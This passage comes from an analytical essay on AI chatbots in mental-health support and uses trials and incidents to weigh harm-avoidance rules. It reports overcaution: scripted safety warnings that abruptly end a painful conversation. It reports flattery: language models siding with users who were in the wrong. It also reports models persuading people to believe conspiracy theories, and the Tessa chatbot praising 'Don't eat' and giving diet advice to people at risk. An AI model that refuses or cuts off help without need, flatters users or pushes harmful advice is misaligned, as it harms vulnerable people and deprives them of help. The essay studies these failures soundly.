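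Only 22% said they were very likely to use the services. Among the others, 53% said they just wanted to chat, 43% didn't want the police called, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense. Smaller numbers distrusted professionals or didn't have a phone. For most of these people, a phone number alone didn't remove the main obstacle.

Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

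| Outcome | List only | List plus conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Used a crisis service, among people who replied | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Used one, if nobody who failed to reply did so | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Used a crisis text line, among people who replied | 14.4% | 18.5% |
| Used a suicide hotline, among people who replied | 4.6% | 5.2% |

Among people who replied, the conversation led about one extra person in 11 to use crisis services. If nobody who didn't reply used a service, the figure was one in 23. Either would be a good result for a short automated exchange. The increase was larger for the text line than for the hotline, which would make sense for people who wanted to chat or had no phone, but the trial was too small to establish a difference between the services.

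Koko's control group is unusually relevant to rules that only require assistants to avoid harm. Most trials of digital help use a waiting list as the control, but in this trial both groups had the same app and saw the same crisis services. The difference in their outcomes estimates what people lose when an assistant gives them a crisis line's number and does nothing more.

### Doubts about the Koko result

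Only 41% of people answered the follow-up question, and those the bot had classed as high risk were slightly less likely to answer. The answers were self-reported. The treatment group had already told the bot how likely they were to use the services, so they may have felt more pressure to say they had used them. Jaroszewski's statistical analysis plan for the trial (2018) is dated almost a year after recruitment ended, which makes it harder to be sure the researchers chose their main outcome before they saw the data. Morris also co-founded Koko.

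It is also unclear which part of the conversation helped. People who explored more reasons, or particular reasons, were no more likely to use a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the opening question itself may have had an effect, perhaps by making people think about the services slightly longer.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested a similar conversation in the Netherlands. They recruited people who had taken a self-test on the national helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and said they were not very likely to contact it. All 1,222 were supposed to choose a reason for not contacting the helpline from a list. Half then got a message written for that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the other half got general advice.

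At the end, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of calling later, from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, but intentions predict behaviour only weakly. Among Koko users who had said they were very likely to use a service and who answered the follow-up, nearly a third had not used one.

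The two results may be compatible. Both groups in the Dutch trial had to say why they might not call, so if answering that question is what helped Koko's users, it would have helped both groups equally. About a third of each group clicked through, while fewer than a tenth of the website's usual test-takers go on to the contact page. This is at most weak evidence that the question helped, because the trial's participants were volunteers and had to choose between a helpline button and an exit button. Timing could also explain the difference between the two results. Van der Burgt and colleagues counted only immediate clicks, whereas Koko's users had typically had about 11 hours to act.

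A trial with three groups could distinguish between these explanations. The first group would get a helpline number, the second would get the number and the question, and the third would get both, plus a response to the reason they gave. With participants' consent, the helpline could confirm who got in touch, so the trial wouldn't have to rely on self-reports.

The most common reason in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." Koko's researchers also came across this reason but left it out of the menu, because the bot couldn't know whether the person was wrong and might seem dismissive. The man with the CV would probably give the same reason for not seeing a doctor. An assistant would have to ask how much he drinks, or offer him a short questionnaire, because a fact about the police wouldn't settle whether his problem is serious enough. It would also have to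 accept that he might be right.

### When a safety message interrupts the conversation

Many people in crisis now talk to general assistants. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so that is about a million people a week.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit replies that could encourage self-harm. Ni and Yang summarize earlier evaluations in which models reliably refused explicit requests for suicide methods but responded inconsistently to vaguer signs of distress. Some of the models' referrals were unclear or hard to act on. Refusing dangerous requests is the clearest part of a requirement to avoid harm, so it is not surprising that the models did this best.

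OpenAI asks its models to do more than refuse, but neither its Model Spec nor its October 2025 update on recognising distress requires the model to find out whether the user will call the number it gives. Newer models may do better at this, but grading their replies wouldn't show whether anyone got help.

Safety messages can also do harm. Ni and Yang describe a social media post by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot while discussing trauma and self-harm. An automatic warning interrupted the conversation and left the user distressed and helpless. Other users have described such messages as awkward or arbitrary, or as a kind of rejection. Ni and Yang call this abrupt refusal secondary harm and worry that it could discourage people from seeking help again.

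The evidence for this concern is thin. The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, built around one anonymised post and comments from earlier research. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how many people have called someone because of a warning. But the concern is plausible, and it is awkward for a developer that only requires its assistant to avoid harm. If someone has just disclosed something painful and the assistant ends the conversation with a scripted message, they may be worse off than if they had never started it. In that case, the safety message itself violates the requirement to avoid harm.

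Ni and Yang propose that assistants keep talking to users while steering them toward help. The assistant would explain its limits before any crisis. During one, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, say which of its rules applied and offer a few safe options, such as writing to a trusted friend or planning a call to a helpline. It would also ask what might make reaching out easier, much as Koko's bot did. The proposal is untested. Talking to the assistant might help some people feel well enough to call a helpline, but there is a risk that others would feel better and decide they no longer needed to. More than half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat, which a warm, patient assistant would let them do.

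### Chatbots, friends and therapists

In a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, about 34% had used chatbots for mental health support at least once and 27% had done so within the past month, according to HealthDay (2026). Those who had done so in the past month were 50% more likely than others to have sought advice from friends and 63% more likely to have turned to family, but no more likely to have seen a mental health professional.

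The survey can't establish that chatbots encourage people to open up to those around them, or that they don't lead people to therapy, because it recorded people's habits without trying to change them. Recent chatbot users were 2.2 times as likely to have significant symptoms of depression. A woman whose depression is getting worse may talk to both ChatGPT and her sister because of it, without one conversation causing the other, or her sister may have suggested the chatbot.

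The lack of a link with professional care is just as hard to interpret. People with more symptoms would normally need more care, so an equal rate of care could mean that chatbots are replacing therapists. It could also mean that people turn to chatbots because they can't afford a therapist. Jon-Patrick Allem, the study's senior researcher, mentions cost and access as possible reasons. Or chatbots may lead some users to therapy and others away from it, with little overall effect. Users most often cited constant availability, followed by feeling less judged than when talking to people (PhillyVoice, 2026), which fits more than one of these explanations.

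A RAND survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, described in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), points in a different direction. In the published paper, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), those who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health apparently had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for advice on it. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because RAND's participants were younger and a physician need not be a therapist, but neither can show what effects chatbots have. The Mindsurf trial could, because it assigned access at random, and it found that the app made women more likely to see a therapist. Researchers could test a general assistant the same way by randomising whether it asks distressed users what is keeping them from professional care.

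### When services are full or too expensive

A referral is of little use if the clinic has a six-month queue or charges more than the patient can pay. Sin accepts that the Limbic chatbot got more people through the referral form, then asks, "But to what end?" She worries that it may only move the bottleneck from the form to the waiting list. She also notes that online referral does little for people who lack the skills or means to use the internet, who are often those most in need of care.

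The early figures from Limbic are reassuring. Waiting times did not change significantly in the three months after launch, and The Mental Elf reports no sign of a fall in clinical assessments. But a queue may take longer than three months to build. The chatbot could ease the pressure by collecting information that clinicians would otherwise have to gather. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* describes a separate study in which patients who used Limbic waited less, dropped out less and recovered more often than patients assessed in the usual way. That study was also observational, so the services or patients may have differed in other ways.

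If a service can't treat more people, each new patient delays someone else. The person who was referred benefits, but the total gain may be close to zero. It could still be positive if the chatbot brings in people with greater needs who would otherwise have stayed away, as the increases among minority patients might suggest. However, Habicht and colleagues counted referrals and didn't measure how much those patients improved.

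Cost reduces the value of a referral but doesn't remove it. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers whom counsellors at a US suicide prevention line had referred to further care. About 60% of those with health insurance followed the referral, compared with 36% of those without. The gap was larger between callers already in treatment (77%) and everyone else (26%). Many of those already in treatment might have gone to their next appointment anyway, so the overall rate of 42% overstates what the referrals achieved.

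For these callers, the main barriers to using care were attitudes and practical difficulties as well as money, according to a summary of the same study in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*. An assistant can't shorten a queue or pay for insurance, but it can ask what is in a person's way instead of giving everyone the same list of phone numbers. Someone who can't afford private therapy may need help finding a free service, and someone facing a long wait may need something useful to do in the meantime.

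## Challenging a plan that would hurt the user

Koko's bot asked people what was stopping them from contacting a crisis service. An assistant could ask a similar question when a user wants help with a plan that may hurt her, such as cutting off a close friend. An assistant that is only required to avoid harm has little reason to ask, and in tests, assistants from 2025 usually took the user's side.

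Chatbots can change people's minds by arguing with them. In the best-known trial, a conversation of about eight minutes reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly a fifth, and the change lasted at least two months. But an assistant knows far more about public events like the moon landing than about a user's friendships, so this result may not carry over to personal decisions.

### Four ways to respond

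Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a message ending a 12-year friendship. Her friend missed her birthday and then posted photos from someone else's party. She wants the message to be cold and final. The assistant could:

1. Refuse to write it.
2. Write it as requested.
3. Write it and add a warning that she may want to wait a day before sending it.
4. Ask about the plan first, for example whether her friend knows she is hurt, and then help with whatever she decides.

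Another user wants to eat 500 calories a day for the three weeks before a wedding. The table shows how each response would fare under a harm floor.

| Response | Message ending a friendship | 500-calorie diet |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Permitted | Permitted |
| Comply | Permitted | Probably forbidden |
| Comply with a warning | Permitted | Permitted only if the warning reduces the risk enough |
| Ask first | Permitted | Permitted |

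A requirement only to avoid harm doesn't make the assistant choose any particular one of these responses. The expected harm from writing the message is small, because the woman could have written it herself in five minutes and some friendships ought to end. The assistant can therefore choose whichever response does the task best. Usually that means writing the message, since a question delays her and may annoy her.

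The diet is different because a detailed meal plan could make it easier for someone to starve herself. Refusing meets the requirement to avoid harm but doesn't help her. Asking questions could reveal that a doctor is supervising the diet, or that she would be happy with a safer one, and the assistant could then help. A developer who only wants to avoid harm therefore has some reason to build an assistant that asks questions when a request is almost harmful enough to refuse. That reason rarely applies when a user wants to end a friendship or resign in a temper.

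A warning is less trouble than a question, but everyone gets the same warning whatever their reasons. If the assistant asks and the woman answers that she has tried to talk to her friend three times, it can stop questioning the plan and help her write a good message. OpenAI's Model Spec allows this kind of polite pushback.

### How often assistants took the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. This is the sycophancy study that Tappin criticises, and it used three sets of text:

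- **Advice questions.** Models endorsed the user's actions far more often than the people who had answered the same 3,027 questions, who did so 39% of the time. The researchers give the gap as 48%, apparently in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.
- **Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.** The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Models sided with the author in 51% of cases.
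- **Statements about harmful actions.** These 6,560 statements described things such as lying to an employer or forging a signature. Models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

In one of the Reddit posts, described by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

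The Reddit result is weaker than it looks because the test can't distinguish a model that flatters people from one that is bad at judging disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report, in a preprint with the same title, that the models could answer only that the poster was or was not at fault. Every poster in the set was at fault by the forum's standards, so a model that answered at random would have sided with about half of them.

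For the other two measures, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because human annotators couldn't reliably sort the rest. For a typical model, they counted about 29% of replies to the advice questions and 22% of replies to the harmful statements. They would have excluded a reply that wrote the woman's message without comment. The preprint reports that models still endorsed users much more than humans did when the researchers included the unsorted replies, so the general finding probably holds. But the main endorsement rates cover only replies that take a position, and an assistant under a harm floor may often take none.

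Tappin points out that the humans in the comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit or professional advice columnists, who had no relationship with the person to protect. The study therefore can't establish that people hear more flattery from chatbots than from their friends. It does show that the models often failed to give the kind of outside view people might ask a stranger for.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have since replaced these as their makers' leading products, and the rates for current assistants could be higher or lower. The researchers have released their datasets, so others can repeat the tests on newer models.

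### What flattery does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either defended or criticised them, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

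In the third experiment, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers told the model to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how the flattering version changed people's ratings compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | First imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflict |
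|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | 2.07 higher | 1.03 higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.34 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 higher | 0.46 higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 0.83 higher | 0.61 higher |

Trust in the AI's competence rose too, by 6% in the imagined dispute and 8% in the real one. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a person made a clear difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or their point of view, which may be part of the explanation.

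Tappin's objection that few people would otherwise hear such harsh criticism matters less here. The loss is how much worse off users are with an assistant that doesn't challenge them than with an otherwise identical one that does, and this experiment comes close to measuring that.

The study's main flaw for this purpose is that it had no neutral group. The results would look the same whether the flattering AI made people less willing to apologise or the critical one made them more willing. The critical AI also condemned people, which makes it a poor model of an AI that asks whether they have talked to their friend. Participants discussed past, fairly minor conflicts and reported only what they intended to do, so we don't know how many apologised.

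Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (quoted in Stanford University, 2026). That could happen, but a single conversation can't show it.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The trial that reduced conspiracy beliefs is better evidence that a challenge can have a lasting effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the analysis included only those above 50. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to each person's evidence. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

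In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, an effect of 1.15 SD. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points, or 0.79 SD. The reduction hadn't noticeably faded when the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

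Most of them remained believers after the conversation, though 27% of the treatment group in the first experiment had dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, says in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that the longings behind such beliefs remain. If the same is true of personal plans, an assistant might persuade the woman that her friend meant no harm without making her any less lonely.

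Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reproduces the expression of concern that *Science* published about the paper in 2026. The researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted that September cover 2,044 believers with complete ratings, compared with 2,190 in the original paper. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and lasts two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments, which I find more reassuring than the reanalysis.

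New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a later study that tested the method when there were few facts to cite. Soon after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, researchers recruited a total of 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about one of these events. Conversations with an AI reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. Where little was known, the AI relied more on warning against hasty conclusions and asking people to question their own evidence. An assistant would have to do much the same with the woman's friendship, since it can't look up why her friend missed the birthday.

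The smaller effect, 0.38 SD, may be a better guide to what such questioning can do. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an earlier account of the Trump experiment, reports this effect and attributes it to critical thinking and caution as well as factual rebuttal. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot asked believers to reflect on their uncertainties, and they also held their beliefs less firmly afterwards.

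### Drawing out a smoker's own reasons

Counsellors have a method for challenging people without arguing, called motivational interviewing. They use it with people who are ambivalent, meaning that they see reasons to change a habit and reasons to keep it. The counsellor doesn't act as an expert or tell clients what to do, but helps them find their own motives for change. Suppose the man with the CV has agreed to talk about his drinking. The conversation would go roughly like this:

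1. The counsellor starts with small talk, because going straight to the habit can make people defensive.
2. She asks an open question, such as what a drink in the evening does for him.
3. She restates his answer in different words, which is called a simple reflection. This encourages him to keep thinking about it.
4. She links it to something else he has said, which is a complex reflection. For instance, he wants to be sharp at interviews, yet he sleeps badly after drinking.
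5. She affirms something he has done well, such as starting to look for work again.
6. She listens for "change talk", such as "I should cut down", and "sustain talk", such as "it's the only thing that relaxes me". As long as sustain talk dominates, she keeps exploring his reasons.
7. When he argues less for carrying on, she asks what he might try first. A plan offered too early can put him off changing.

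She challenges him in the fourth step by comparing one of his own goals with his behaviour. He can reject the comparison without defending himself against her opinion.

Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, built a chatbot called MIBot that uses motivational interviewing with smokers. More than half of smokers are ambivalent about quitting, and many of them would not have been ready to join the txt2stop trial. An earlier version, MIBot v5.2, combined scripted and generated text and made smokers more ready to quit. The new version runs GPT-4o with a long prompt that engineers and clinicians revised over many test conversations. With early drafts of the prompt, the chatbot talked too much, made assumptions about how much people smoked, and moved on to planning too soon.

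A separate copy of GPT-4o checks each reply for anything that might encourage self-harm, including a suggestion to smoke, and has the chatbot rewrite the reply if necessary. This check works like a requirement to avoid harm, but the chatbot also has a positive aim. Ali and colleagues added the check because OpenAI's safeguards don't catch replies that are harmless in general but counterproductive in counselling.

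In a test of MIBot, 106 smokers talked to the chatbot, typically for about 19 minutes. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An automated assessment found that 98% of the chatbot's replies were consistent with motivational interviewing, a higher rate than for human counsellors. Participants rated it as less empathetic than people usually rate human counsellors.

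The increase in confidence is hard to interpret because there was no control group. The researchers had also selected these 106 people from a group of 159, mostly because their confidence was low. People who score unusually low one day tend to score higher a week later anyway, so part of the gain could come from this selection. Participants were paid and knew what the chatbot was for, which may have raised their scores further. Confidence predicts quitting but is only a proxy for it, and saliva tests in the txt2stop trial showed how unreliable smokers' own reports can be. I would treat MIBot as evidence that a language model can conduct this kind of conversation competently, but as only weak evidence that the conversation helps.

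A chatbot that Steenstra and colleagues developed in 2024 is more relevant to the man with the CV, because it counsels people about alcohol. According to Ali and colleagues, its developers compared its language, safety and counselling skills with those of humans, but that comparison can't show whether anyone drank less.

### From beliefs and cigarettes to personal plans

None of these trials tested whether a challenge stops people who are about to do something self-destructive, and their differences from that situation matter for the result.

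In the conspiracy trials, the AI could draw on more evidence than most believers, and there was a correct answer. It wouldn't have these advantages with a personal plan. The woman knows far more about her friendship than the assistant, which has only her side of it, in three sentences. Changing her mind might also have unpleasant consequences, such as having to apologise, whereas a person can privately give up a theory about the moon landing.

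There is little doubt that quitting smoking is healthier, and a smoker who isn't persuaded today can quit next month. A resignation letter takes a second to send and may be impossible to take back, so even a short delay could be valuable. A question from the assistant might cause that delay without changing the user's mind. The conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues is closest in subject, but most of its participants were looking back on something they had already done.

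Researchers could test this by recruiting people who want help with a difficult message and randomly assigning them to an assistant that writes it immediately or one that asks a single question first. A month later, they would ask each person whether they had sent the message and were glad about it. A third group could get the message with a standard warning, to check whether the question has more effect than a warning.

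### When the challenge is wrong or unwelcome

The assistant will sometimes misread the situation. The friend who missed the birthday may have belittled the woman for years, and she may have mentioned only the latest slight. Suppose 100 people ask for a message ending a friendship, and 20 of them would regret sending it. If a question from the assistant leads five of those 20 to hold off, it saves five friendships. But if it also persuades five of the other 80 to stay, those five remain in friendships they would be better off leaving.

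Most people in this example have good reasons for their plan, so the assistant needs to be very reluctant to talk anyone out of it. It is better to ask about the reasons than to argue, and to ask only once. Someone with good reasons can give them in a sentence, and the assistant can then get on with the message.

Users may also resent being questioned. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering AI, and such preferences can influence how developers train their models. But after eight rounds with an AI told to regard their behaviour as morally unacceptable, people rated their likelihood of using it again only 0.61 points lower than those who had been flattered. A polite question should put off fewer people. However, these participants were being paid to stay, and a customer can switch to another assistant mid-conversation.

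The most serious risk is that a persuasive assistant can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told language models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. Users therefore can't be relied on to notice when an assistant is misleading them.

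Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could undo the damage. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Its refusals suggest that training can limit this kind of misuse, but they don't show how readily the model flatters its users.

An accuracy rule would protect the woman less than it protects someone discussing a conspiracy theory. An assistant could urge her to keep or drop her friend using only true statements, for example by dwelling on the 12 good years or on the missed birthday. It could also steer her with questions, since asking what she would miss about the friendship invites a different answer from asking how often this has happened. It would be fairer to ask both, or to ask what she wants to happen after she sends the message, and let her weigh the considerations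 herself.

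## The Tessa chatbot and the withdrawal of help

In May 2023 Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, gave weight-loss advice on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. A diet of 500 calories a day is risky for almost anyone, but even a limit of 2,000, which is ordinary advice for someone trying to lose weight, can harm someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within a day of receiving screenshots of the advice.

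An earlier version of Tessa had helped women in a randomised trial, so some users probably lost help when it was removed. Nobody seems to have measured how much. The same goes for Woebot, a therapy app that closed in 2025, and for a law Illinois passed that summer to restrict AI therapy.

### The version that researchers tested

Fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder get treatment, according to *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022). The researchers already had an online prevention course, which worked better when a person gave users feedback and encouragement. Paying enough people to do that for everyone at risk wasn't realistic, so they built a chatbot to provide some of that support.

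Over text message or Facebook Messenger, Tessa took users through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as the media, exercise and bingeing. It started each conversation and encouraged users to complete two a week. The researchers wrote the course's replies in advance. Software from X2AI, the company that ran Tessa and later became Cass, classified each user message as positive or negative and selected a matching reply.

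In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. The women's average age was 21, according to The Hospitalist. The table compares the two groups.

| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | 0.20 SD lower with Tessa | 0.19 SD lower |
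| Overall eating disorder symptoms | 0.29 SD lower | No clear difference |
| Belief that thin is ideal | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Odds of not having an eating disorder | 2.4 times as high | 2.1 times as high |

The last row matters most, but it reports odds, which can make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose 10 in 100 women on the waiting list would have had an eating disorder at six months. Based on the trial's result, that would fall to about 5 in 100, with a margin of error from about 3 to 8. As in the Mindsurf trial, using a waiting list as the comparison may have inflated the benefit.

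The scripted version also made mistakes. Chan and colleagues reviewed transcripts from 2,409 early users. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. Another said she had felt best about her body when she could see her bones, and Tessa praised her for remembering a time when she felt confident. Some users kept getting messages after typing "STOP" because the unsubscribe function had failed.

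The researchers fixed most of these problems by reading transcripts every month. The reading took at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and repairs. By the end they were finding only minor errors, but the corrected reply to "Don't eat" just thanked the user for thinking about the question.

### What changed, and who knew

According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA began offering Tessa in February 2022 to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to people it believed already had one. Later that year, Cass added generative AI, which let Tessa compose new answers to users' questions.

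In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its suggestions included healthy eating habits, so she asked for details. In WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she recalls Tessa telling her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA first issued a statement dismissing her claims and later deleted it, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. Gizmodo reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice when she tried Tessa.

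By then, Tessa differed from the tested version in several ways.

| | Version the researchers studied | Version online in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Written in advance | Some written in advance, some generated |
| Intended users | Women aged 18 to 30 at risk | Website visitors at risk |
| People with an eating disorder | Screened out of the trial and referred elsewhere | Not the intended users, but Maxwell could still ask about eating disorders |
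| Finding mistakes | Researchers read transcripts every month | Cass fixed mistakes that users reported |

NEDA and Cass agree that Cass made the upgrade but disagree about whether it had permission. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had told the charity, which would have refused. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and Cass never explained this one.

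NEDA's explanation also changed. In a statement to Cheddar, it said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that someone had hacked Tessa. Thompson then told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). Many people were testing Tessa that week because news reports had said it was replacing NEDA's helpline, but Maxwell opened with a question that any visitor might have asked.

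NEDA had also received earlier warnings. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots in which Tessa told Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws said this advice came from the scripted text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said her team had not written it. It may have come from Cass's wider platform, which had its own modules. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature, though Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen the feature fail months before Maxwell did, possibly without realising that the answer was generated.

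Nobody knows how many users got diet advice. Thompson said that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, were "off messaging". That is close to the rate of potentially harmful messages in the UK trial, but NEDA didn't explain how it had classified the messages. Maxwell and Conason were both professionals testing what Tessa would do, and testers ask different questions from people seeking help. Nobody followed ordinary users to find out whether the advice had made any of them ill, so the harm is plausible but hasn't been measured.

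The trial of Tessa never covered the generative feature, though the case is sometimes taken as a failure of clinical trials. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI and eating disorders, cites a chatbot suspended in 2023 as a sign that flaws can occur even after validation in randomised trials. Sharp, Torous and West (2023) write in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that researchers can't assume a chatbot will produce the same results after a software upgrade. They also doubt that the original version of Tessa was purely rule-based, since it used AI to choose among replies.

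### Would a harm floor have caught it?

The advice to lose a pound or two a week would have been ordinary in the Diabetes Prevention Program, where weight loss is the goal. Rauws said that Cass had restricted the AI to authoritative sources and that the diet advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. Neither precaution dealt with the problem, because accurate weight-loss advice can still encourage someone with an eating disorder to restrict her food.

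A harm floor would forbid this advice in principle, but a developer has to estimate the harm for the right people. Suppose that diet tips lower the wellbeing of someone with an eating disorder by 0.5 SD and have no effect on anyone else. The average harm then depends on where the chatbot is used:

General assistant, where 2% of users have an eating disorder: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD

Eating disorders website, where 60% do: 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 SD

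These numbers are invented, but they show how the same reply could pass on one website and fail on another. They also show a weakness in averaging, because the affected users on the general assistant are hurt just as badly but are outweighed in the average by the other 98%.

NEDA already had something like a harm floor. Thompson said the diet advice was against its policy, and the charity removed Tessa as soon as it accepted that the chatbot had given that advice. But NEDA had no check on the software its visitors were using. A general safety filter might not have helped, because a 2,000-calorie limit looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know who is reading it.

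Repeating the researchers' monthly review after the 2022 upgrade would have had a better chance of catching mistakes. The review took about ten hours of reading a month, which a small charity could have managed, although reviewers could still have missed rare mistakes.

### What NEDA's users had instead

KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that NEDA was also closing its human helpline, which had served nearly 70,000 people in the previous year. Tessa had reached 5,289 people since its launch, so the closure of the helpline affected many more people than the loss of Tessa, which happened at about the same time.

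Thompson said that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline. But in a recorded call on 31 March 2023, the chair of NEDA's board told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa". Four days earlier, staff had notified NEDA that their vote to unionise had been certified. NEDA denied that the closure was connected to the union and blamed a surge in demand since the pandemic.

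NEDA's managers also cited legal risk. More callers were in crisis, which the volunteers weren't trained to handle, and new reporting duties had raised the organization's insurance premiums. A developer that keeps its assistant away from users' personal problems may be making a similar calculation.

The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. After the helpline closed, NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, and it directed people in crisis to 988, the national crisis line. Some former users may have found better help that way. Others may have found nothing, as one volunteer feared. There seems to be no published count of either group. Ostroff, who had complained about Tessa months earlier, asked what NEDA was doing "with all those people".

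### Why Woebot closed

Woebot, the CBT-based chatbot that helped new mothers in a trial, launched in 2017. New Atlas describes it as a tool for people who are waiting to see a psychologist or are between appointments. Its maker retired the app on 30 June 2025 and let users download their conversations until then, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot without a scandal like NEDA's. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) requirements for marketing authorisation. The FDA had also given developers no guidance on testing products built on large language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports her view that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it.

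This is only her side of the story, and founders rarely blame weak demand or their own decisions. But Woebot Health had tested a generative version of its technology in a randomised trial, which Cass apparently had not done. Campellone, Flom and colleagues describe the trial in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. The company lost its app anyway, and its remaining team of nine began work on a new product that would avoid the FDA. If other companies do the same, strict approval rules could leave users with fewer tested products and more untested ones.

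The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, but none for mental health, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### The Illinois law

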